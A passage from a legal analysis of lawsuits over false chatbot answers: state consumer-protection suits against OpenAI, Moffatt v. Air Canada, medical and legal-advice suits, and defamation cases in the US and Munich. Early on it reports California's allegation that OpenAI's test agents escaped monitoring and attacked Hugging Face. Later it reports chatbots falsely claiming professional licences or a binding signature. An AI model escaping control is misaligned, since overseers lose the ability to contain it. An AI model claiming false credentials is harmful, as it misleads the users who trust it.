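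Texas law is also more lenient about omissions than about false claims. Under the state's list of deceptive practices, omitting a fact is a violation only if the business knew the fact and withheld it to get customers to buy. Texas could probably prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT fabricates information. It would be harder to prove that the company hid this to win customers, because OpenAI publishes warnings about errors.

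California's case concerns OpenAI's assurances about safety testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments with constant monitoring. In July 2026, agents running on such models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software, for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

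California is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and an order to remove the public danger. The assurances about testing are better evidence than a slogan because they are specific enough to check. But they have little to do with whether ChatGPT gives correct answers, and it is less clear that someone choosing a chatbot subscription would care how the developer contains its experiments.

The states have yet to prove these allegations. Even if a judge refused to dismiss the accuracy claims, that ruling would not establish that the advertisements misled anyone.

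### The theory behind the accuracy claims

The accuracy claims share the theory that a company may not sell a product as reliable, or as safe for tasks where false answers can cause harm, if it knows the product makes things up. Because these claims target OpenAI's own advertising for ChatGPT, they largely avoid the disputes over Section 230 and the connection to trade that a suit over one of ChatGPT's answers would raise.

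OpenAI's warnings are the first obstacle for the states. Florida alleges at one point that the company makes "no effort" to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. That is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, at least where the danger is a wrong answer. The narrower allegation, that the advertisements leave out this risk, is easier to defend, because someone may see an advertisement and subscribe before reading the notice. The warnings also help the states prove that OpenAI knew about the errors it warns users to expect.

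Praising a product that is known to make mistakes is not always deceptive. A carmaker that knows some of its cars will break down can still call them reliable if breakdowns are rare enough. The states therefore need to show that ChatGPT was wrong more often, or about more serious matters, than the advertising led people to believe. A broad allegation that it "often" gives false information is not enough to show this. The states could instead use error rates for tax questions or drug interactions, which would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had measured them before promoting ChatGPT for those purposes.

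Vague slogans make the comparison difficult. "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" specifies no subject or success rate, so OpenAI can call it puffery. The eight states make the claim more definite by adding that ChatGPT works "without the need for human oversight", a phrase that appears to be their own description of the advertising's message. If OpenAI never used those words, the states would have to prove that reasonable customers understood the advertisements that way. DoNotPay was easier to challenge because it had promised "perfectly valid legal documents".

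The claim about data science is much more precise, but Florida does not say that OpenAI misreported the test result behind it. A model can do better than people at data analysis and still state a tax rule that does not exist. Similarly, a farmer who sees ChatGPT diagnose a crop disease in an advertisement might reasonably expect useful help without expecting every diagnosis to be right.

The states may find it hardest to prove that the marketing, rather than the answers, misled people. Many people try ChatGPT because a friend or colleague uses it, and start to trust it after it answers a few questions well. If one of them then follows false medical advice, the advice misled them, whether or not they saw an advertisement. The deaths and injuries in the complaints are evidence of how serious a false answer can be, but not of what the advertisements led people to expect.

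A survey could help separate the two. Researchers could show one group the tamale advertisement and another a neutral video about ChatGPT, then ask both groups whether ChatGPT can price products correctly without anyone checking. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second said yes, the advertisement would account for only five percentage points. That would be weak evidence, because it is well below the share that courts have accepted as a significant minority. A gap as wide as the one in *ECM* would be very strong evidence.

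An attorney general can win an injunction without connecting each injured user to an advertisement. The connection matters more when the state asks for refunds or damages. A customer who subscribed because of a false promise about tax returns has a good argument for a refund, while someone who subscribed to practise Spanish and never saw the promise has a much weaker one. By contrast, a business owner who sued OpenAI over legal guidance bases her claim partly on what the chatbot told her, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

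The man in case B would gain little from a suit like this, because the civil penalties would not go to him and a refund would cover only his subscription. The developer in case D has given a state almost everything missing from the cases against OpenAI, including an exact accuracy figure for a specific subject and an internal test that contradicts it.

### Chatbots that claim credentials

Attorneys general had warned AI companies about false answers before most of these lawsuits. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about "delusional" chatbot outputs and demanded more quality control and other safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). A company that received the letter would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to know about the problem, although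 the letter did not create a new legal duty.

States have also acted against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Kentucky sued the company under its consumer-protection law, mainly over harm to children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws.

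Pennsylvania's licensing action against the same company, over personas that posed as psychiatrists, concerns fabrication more directly. A licensing case has an advantage over the suits against OpenAI because the state can check the persona's claim against its own register of doctors, without having to find an advertisement or work out what a slogan implied. The law firm Troutman reports that other attorneys general are also applying licensing laws to AI.

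The same facts would also fit a deception claim well, as with the therapist persona in *Garcia*. People are likely to give more weight to advice about medication if they think it comes from a psychiatrist. Florida similarly alleges that ChatGPT's emotional language and use of "I" falsely present it as having human characteristics. That claim is weaker because most adults know that a program can write "I" without being a person, but they have no similar general knowledge that would lead them to doubt a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence. Character.AI's best defence would be that its users know the characters are fictional. That is convincing when a chatbot plays a wizard, but less so when it offers psychiatric help and claims to be licensed in a specific state.

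## Negligent misrepresentation and the customer who relied on the answer

Customers usually need a private claim to recover what a false answer cost them. The closest fit is negligent misrepresentation, the basis of the best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

### What the customer must prove

Canadian courts take the elements of negligent misrepresentation from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), a Supreme Court case about a man who moved from Calgary to Ottawa for a job. His interviewer had described a software project as if it were certain to go ahead, although the company had not approved the funding. Many American courts follow section 552 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, under which a business that carelessly supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions" must pay for the financial loss of those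 who justifiably rely on it.

| | Canada | Restatement (US) | FTC deception case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | A special relationship between the parties | Information supplied in the course of business, to a limited group, for a kind of transaction the supplier had in mind | Not needed |
| Statement | Untrue, inaccurate or misleading | False | Likely to mislead, even if literally true |
| Lack of care | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
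| Reliance | The claimant's own, and reasonable | The claimant's own, and justifiable | Not needed, but the claim must be material |
| Loss | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

State law varies, but California treats negligent misrepresentation as a form of deceit, in which the defendant makes a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it and intends the other person to rely on it. That definition is awkward to apply to a chatbot's answer, because nobody at the company had any belief about whether the answer was true.

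Courts limit the duty because a statement can easily spread to many people. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against making accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". For similar reasons, courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Negligent misrepresentation is one of the main exceptions, so judges look closely at whom the defendant was informing and for what purpose.

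### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to leave immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

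The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another Air Canada page, headed "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto that day for C$794.98, and on 16 November bought a ticket home for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, and in February sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

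Moffatt brought the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) inferred that claim from Moffatt's account of relying on the chatbot. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because the airline was selling a service to a consumer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to the airline, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The Hamm court later reached the same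 result by applying the UWG.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way to know which part was right. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and applied well within the 90 days, which supported that conclusion.

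To calculate the loss, Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Air Canada gave no evidence of that fare, so he accepted C$380 each way and added taxes and charges. The award was:

- C$650.88 in damages
- C$36.14 in interest
- C$125 in tribunal fees

The total was C$812.02. The calculation contains two small errors, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto, with charges, comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. By the decision's figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

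### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal decides claims of up to C$5,000, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares it to Ontario's Small Claims Court. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts or its own members in later cases.

Air Canada, represented by an employee, also left large gaps in its evidence. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not provide the relevant part, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of proof. The airline gave him no information about how the chatbot worked, and he had no test results or maintenance records. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, in effect inferring carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A company that could show it had tested its bot on hundreds of questions about refunds might persuade another judge that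 it had taken reasonable care.

The chatbot may not have fabricated its answer the way a language model does. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer reads like prewritten text. If so, the airline could have found the mistake by reading its own script, whereas a fabrication is harder to find in advance because it may not appear in testing.

Later judges can therefore adopt Rivers' view of the website more safely than his finding of negligence. His view of the website depends on the airline's decision to answer customers through a chatbot, which was obvious from the screenshot. But Rivers knew almost nothing about how well the airline looked after the chatbot, and the negligence finding depends on that.

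### What a developer owes a stranger

Air Canada was explaining the terms of its own tickets, whereas a general chatbot answers questions about almost anything for people its developer has never met. American courts have often refused to impose a duty of care on businesses that supply information to the public.

In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), an investor paid for an electronic news service and lost money after reading a report that failed to say its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York City court treated him like a newspaper reader and held that paying for the service did not create the special relationship he needed to recover damages. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became so ill that they needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit still held that the publisher had no duty to check the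 book's accuracy.

A chatbot differs from a newspaper or an encyclopedia in ways that favour the user's claim. It writes its answer for one person, who may have described the problem in detail and explained what the answer is for, whereas Dow Jones sent the same report to every subscriber. The developer's own system also generates the answer, while the mushroom book's American publisher had neither written nor edited the book. The UC law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that the core question in these suits is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers.

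The developer can reply that, unlike an adviser, it never agreed to give advice. In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada limited an auditor's duty to the purpose for which it had undertaken to provide its work. In the Nippon Life case below, OpenAI similarly argues that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, RTÉ reports. That argument is weaker if the developer's advertising shows the chatbot doing a professional's work, because the advertisement then looks like an offer to do that work.

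The economic loss rule may give a chatbot developer only limited protection. Illinois has an exception that lets people recover purely financial losses from a business that carelessly supplies false information, if supplying information is what the business does. The exception generally does not cover information that merely accompanies a sale of goods, so it fits a chatbot developer better than a shoe shop. But the information must also guide the customer's business dealings with others, and many personal questions do not involve any.

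### The bridal designer's contracts

Of the pending suits over ChatGPT's advice, *Craddock v. OpenAI* comes closest to testing these rules. The owner of a bridal design business filed it in the Northern District of California on 7 July 2026. She bought a premium subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. According to the Daily Journal, she alleges that ChatGPT wrote incomplete and inconsistent confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers believing they protected her designs. She accuses OpenAI of negligent and intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, breach of contract and violations of California and Colorado consumer law.

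She has a better argument for a duty than an anonymous visitor would, because she paid OpenAI and used the service for the kind of business task she says it promoted. But she still has to identify a false statement. A badly drafted agreement may be a poor product but contain no statement of fact. An assurance that the agreement would protect her designs would be easier to call a misrepresentation.

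Reliance is a more serious problem for her. In a session from midnight to 5 a.m. in July 2025, she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness and asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. OpenAI can argue that someone who demands such a contract already doubts the answers. She can reply that the chatbot then removed her doubts by producing what it called a binding electronic signature under a federal law passed in 2000. That law allows software to form contracts, but only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If ChatGPT had no authority to bind OpenAI, its claim about the signature was a fabrication about OpenAI's own service, like the chatbot's claim in *Garcia* to be a licensed therapist.

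The complaint also addresses California's requirement that the defendant intended the customer to rely on the statement, alleging that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT communicate "authoritatively in the first person". That could show that OpenAI wanted users to trust the chatbot in general, but a judge may require intent connected to the particular statement.

Her losses appear to be purely financial, and some may not have happened yet. She alleges delay, harm to her business, and intellectual property left vulnerable. If no manufacturer has copied a design, a weak confidentiality agreement has exposed her to a risk but may not have cost her much.

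### Medical advice and bodily injury

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and it advised him to rest in a recliner and limit his movement. It told him he need not consider the condition serious until he had had at least eight to ten more episodes. Blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him on 13 July 2025, hours after the chatbot had assured him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". His doctors said the likely cause was his immobility.

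Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, but none for negligent misrepresentation. He needs that claim less because he suffered a physical injury, so the rule against recovering purely economic loss does not apply. The Restatement has a separate rule for careless false information that causes physical harm, but he would have to prove that his reliance was reasonable, and he would lose the claim if the jury found it was not. Under an ordinary negligence claim, California law would reduce his damages in proportion to any fault the jury assigned to him.

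His complaint alleges that ChatGPT's warnings to consult a healthcare provider became rarer as the conversations grew longer. In October 2024, it gave that warning when he asked about numbness in his thigh. By early 2025, it was offering a treatment plan without one, though a small label with a reminder to check important information remained. If the allegation is true, a reasonable user might conclude that the chatbot now knew enough about him to advise him without a doctor.

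OpenAI can point out that the label never changed and that Winters's family urged him to seek medical care. Its spokesperson told CBS News (2026) that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a healthcare provider. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* notes an allegation that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of emotional over-reliance in its own safety documentation before Winters fell ill. That would help him show that the company could foresee the danger, though not that it expected false statements about blood clots.

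The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's answers were likely to make reasonable consumers think it was qualified to give medical advice. To bring this deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law, Winters must have lost money or property, and he alleges that he gave up valuable personal data in exchange for access. If the court does not count that data as property here, he could lose this claim even if the answers were deceptive.

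David Rosenthal, a man from Washington, makes similar allegations in a more recent suit. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He was later hospitalized with mental health problems. Like Winters, he alleges an injury to his health, not just lost money, but his reliance is harder to defend because he would have to explain why it was reasonable to trust the chatbot over a doctor who had treated him.

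Other suits over physical harm follow the same pattern. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that relatives of a man who died of an overdose have sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. These claims concern how OpenAI built ChatGPT and what it warned users about, so a family can pursue them even if some of the dangerous advice was accurate.

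### Nippon Life and the user it did not advise

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff sued over advice ChatGPT gave to someone else. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America settled a disability-benefits case with Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024, and she gave up any further claim. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The chatbot said he was, and she dismissed her lawyers.

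Nippon Life alleges that she then used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case and dozens of other filings across two lawsuits. The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025. One of the filings cited a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina called *Carr v. Gateway*. No such decision exists, although the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case with that name in 2011, also about arbitration. According to the complaint, when ChatGPT was asked about the invented decision, it summarized it and gave the same citation.

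The insurer sued OpenAI in Chicago on 4 March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It did not claim negligent misrepresentation, and such a claim would probably have failed. OpenAI supplied the information to Dela Torre for her use, and the insurer never believed it. The insurer lost money because it had to answer her filings.

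Dela Torre would also struggle to prove reliance. Her lawyer had told her that the settlement was final before she asked ChatGPT, and by mid-February 2025 a judge had agreed with him. She might have a better claim over the invented case if a court had fined her for citing it, since she could not have learned of that error from her lawyer's letter. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not change its terms to prohibit tailored legal advice until October 2025, so it could not rely on that change for earlier answers.

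By choosing interference and abuse of process, Nippon Life avoids the reliance requirement and most of the difficulty over economic loss, but it has to prove knowledge or intent. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" (quoted in Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that the company formed the intent through how it trained the model. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The case was still pending in October 2026.

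Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while describing it as a program that predicts words. The two descriptions are compatible, because a program can produce useful drafts without knowing or intending anything. But OpenAI's argument would be much less useful against a customer who claimed negligent misrepresentation. She would have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty and had been careless in how it built, tested or supplied the service, but not that ChatGPT knew its answer was false.

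### The shoe buyer and the missed deadline

In case A, a Canadian tribunal that followed *Moffatt* would probably find for the customer. The shop was selling shoes to her, its bot misstated the returns policy, and she had no reason to check another page. The shop might argue that the 60-day offer was a promise about the future, which some courts exclude from negligent misrepresentation, but the bot presented the 60 days as existing policy.

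The shop could still defeat her claim, or reduce what she recovers, by disputing its negligence or her loss. If it had tested the bot thoroughly and the false answer was a rare failure, it might not have been negligent, and California's AB 316 would not stop it from presenting that evidence. Her loss depends on what she would have done if the bot had told her the truth. If she would not have bought the shoes, a court could award her the price minus whatever the worn pair is still worth. If she would have bought them anyway, the false answer caused her little or no loss. In Illinois, the shop could also argue that it sells shoes, not information, so she might do better with a contract or consumer-law claim.

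The man in case B faces more obstacles. His best argument for a duty is that he paid for answers and told the chatbot what he needed the deadline for. The developer would cite *Daniel* and say that it sold access to a general tool. Even if a court rejected that comparison, it might not regard challenging a dismissal as a business transaction under the Restatement.

He would then need evidence of carelessness, because even a careful developer's chatbot sometimes gets a date wrong. Internal tests showing that the chatbot often invented deadlines would help him, as would proof that the developer had left out an inexpensive safeguard, such as asking the model twice and withholding conflicting answers. The developer could point to the notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and argue that he should not have relied on its answer. A jury might also think that someone with months of pay at stake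 should have called an adviser.

If he proves all this, he still has to show what the missed deadline cost him. American courts usually require the client of a careless lawyer to prove that the lost case would probably have succeeded, and they could reasonably require the same of him. Suppose the dismissal claim was worth $20,000. He could recover the full amount if he shows a 60% chance that he would have won, but nothing if the chance was only 40%.

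## Defamation cases over invented facts about people and companies

The accountant in case C never relied on the chatbot's answer, so she cannot sue for negligent misrepresentation. The answer harms her because other people may believe it. Defamation law covers this kind of harm, and American and German courts have applied it to false answers from chatbots and AI search tools.

### Whose interest defamation protects

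The elements of defamation vary slightly between American states. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explained that a claimant in Delaware must show that a statement was defamatory, that it reached a third party, that it referred to the claimant, that the third party would understand its defamatory character, and that it caused injury. Lawyers call the second element publication. A single reader is enough, so an answer in a private chat counts as publication if someone other than the claimant received it.

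The US Constitution also requires proof of fault. A private person generally has to prove at least that the defendant was careless about the truth. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The evidence of actual malice has to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

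Defamation law protects reputation, so only the person a statement describes can sue over it. If a customer believes the chatbot's false answer about the accountant and hires a more expensive firm, the customer loses money but has no defamation claim, because the answer did not damage the customer's own reputation.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He asked ChatGPT to open a link to the complaint and describe it. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After more queries, it summarised a complaint that did not exist, in which the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Mark Walters, a radio host who advocates for gun rights, of embezzling the foundation's money.

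Riehl had several reasons to doubt the accusation. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, ChatGPT had also said that the lawsuit was more recent than its "knowledge cutoff date", when its training data ended. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT gave "flat-out fictional responses". He had the real complaint to check against. He also sat on the board of the foundation, for which Walters was a media spokesperson. Within about ninety minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

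Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which sent it back, and in January 2024 the state judge refused to dismiss it. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for her decision.

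Cason first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with the same warnings and experience, would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts" without checking it, and Riehl himself had not believed it.

Her second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would fabricate information. According to the order extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because even a careful developer would be liable for every mistake its language model made. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. The judge also treated him as a public figure, so he needed to prove actual malice. OpenAI's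 expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent such errors, and Walters did not rebut that testimony.

The third ground was damages. Walters admitted at his deposition that the answer had caused him no loss. He could not seek punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and his admission also ruled out damages that a court might otherwise have presumed.

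The first ground is narrower than it may seem. Few readers have the real document open while they read a chatbot's account of it, and few receive a specific warning that the chatbot cannot read that document. Someone who asks about a local accountant would probably have neither. According to Eric Goldman's blog, this kind of lawsuit would no longer be viable if general disclaimers were enough to defeat the claims, but Cason relied on much more than a general disclaimer.

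Walters lost on negligence because he lacked evidence, so another claimant could do better. The test by Kalai and colleagues in which models withheld conflicting answers is the sort of evidence he needed, because it identifies a precaution and measures its effect. AEI, a Washington think tank, expects the ruling to encourage other developers to take care similar to OpenAI's. The blog is more doubtful about using industry practice as the standard, since OpenAI is large enough to set that practice and will nearly always meet it.

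### The other American suits

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the contractor's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers explained that they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The false statements appeared in AI-generated results at the top of the search page, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*.

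Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a key deadline, and a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota courts, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. There appears to have been no ruling on the merits since. If Wolf River counts as a private company, it needs to prove only negligence. It also has unusually direct evidence that people believed the answer, because customers gave a reason when they left.

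Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, sued Microsoft in Maryland in 2023 (*Battle v. Microsoft*) because its Bing search had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a man convicted of conspiring to levy war against the United States. In October 2024 the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service, so the case may never produce a public ruling. People described by a chatbot usually have no contract with its developer, but those who use the developer's products may have given up the right to go to court by accepting its terms.

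Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued both Meta and Google. The Meta case settled in August 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, so no court ruled on it. He sued Google in Delaware that October over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had a criminal record, had shot a man in the leg and had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Starbuck says all the statements were invented, and Google does not contend that any of them is true.

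Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claimant could conceivably win. The ruling therefore lets the case proceed but does not establish that any of the allegations are true.

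Some of the allegations Adams accepted for now are weak. Starbuck says Google's AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying. Adams thought it possible that the AI tracked its users and understood its own design. That is generous, because a language model can make up a precise user count or a confession just as it can make up a birthday. Google's records should show during the exchange of evidence whether either admission has any basis.

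His evidence of notice is more promising. He had complained publicly in 2023 about false answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and a Google employee contacted him. In February 2024 she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 before any of the 22 statements. Adams held that the letters might show that the responsible people at Google knew of the problem and did nothing.

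Notice matters because actual malice depends on what people know, and nobody at a developer knows about a fabrication before the model generates it. A complaint to the developer can change that, but perhaps only for the falsehood it describes. If Starbuck's letters mentioned the Capitol riot and the AI later generated a false claim about a shooting, Google knew that its system fabricated things about him but did not know about that claim. Neither side had shown the judge the letters. Even if the letters listed every statement, Starbuck must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the output had the necessary knowledge, and the company's files alone are not enough to prove it.

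Adams also declined to follow *Walters*, because Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement and because Cason had ruled with a full record of what Riehl saw and knew. Google's disclaimers were not part of the complaint, so Adams left their effect for later.

In September 2026 a federal court in Illinois similarly let part of a case against Google proceed, because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all with its AI answers. The plaintiff, James Keene, is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One version cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, although he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. In January 2026 Google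 had argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the answers as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).

Keene filed a new complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained to Google repeatedly from May 2025, that by his account Google apologised privately for an "unknown error", and that false statements continued until late September 2026. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. He asks for at least $2.5 million on one page of the complaint and, apparently, $250 million on others.

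As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have awarded damages for a chatbot's fabrication. *Starbuck* and *Keene* show that defamation claims over fabrications can survive a first motion to dismiss, while OpenAI won *Walters* only after both sides had gathered evidence.

### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

Two publishers obtained a court order under German law within five months of a false answer from Google's AI Overview. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the name of their online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already paid, and advised readers what to do. Six days later, another overview also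 alleged charges for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place.

Both overviews connected the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention either publisher.

The publishers emailed Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google later showed different overviews, one of which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

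On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court Munich I granted most of the interim injunction the publishers requested. The judgment, LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, rests on a company's right under German civil law to protect its reputation. A court can order anyone who directly interferes with that right to stop, even if they were not at fault.

Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine does not have to act until it receives a specific complaint about an obvious violation, because it cannot be expected to check every page it links to and people could not sensibly use the web without it.

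The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the overviews because they were Google's own content. Google's AI had reworded and restructured the results, starting with an answer to the question. More importantly, the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The company could also compare an overview with its sources without contacting their writers. Overviews were not essential for using the web either, since the ordinary list of links already served that purpose.

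The court also reasoned that the publishers had no claim against the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a harmful fabrication that took some work to disprove. The court therefore refused Google both the exemption for search engines and the one that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content. It also distinguished the 2013 autocomplete decision that Aesthetify had tried to use in Hamm, because an overview gives an answer rather than suggesting a question.

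Google pointed out that the overviews linked to their sources and said users knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines that make sense without the article. The overviews were complete answers with no sign that they might be unreliable, and the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link. The Hamm court had used similar reasoning about Aesthetify's chatbot sixteen days earlier.

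The judgment is less clear about when Google's duty begins. Its main reasoning makes Google liable for its own statement from the start. But the judges also suggested that a duty to check the content might arise only after a complaint. They did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. A future defendant that corrects an overview on the day it hears of the error could cite that passage.

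The court also assessed each accusation separately. It classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false fact. Google still lost on this point because the opinion was based on invented connections and did not express anyone's belief. The judges considered offering AI search mainly a commercial activity. Google had to show that several damaging factual claims were probably true, and complaints from unknown customers on review sites were not enough.

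Two requests by the publishers failed. One concerned the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. This claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to disprove it, and they had offered no evidence. The other concerned a statement that did not appear in either overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw.

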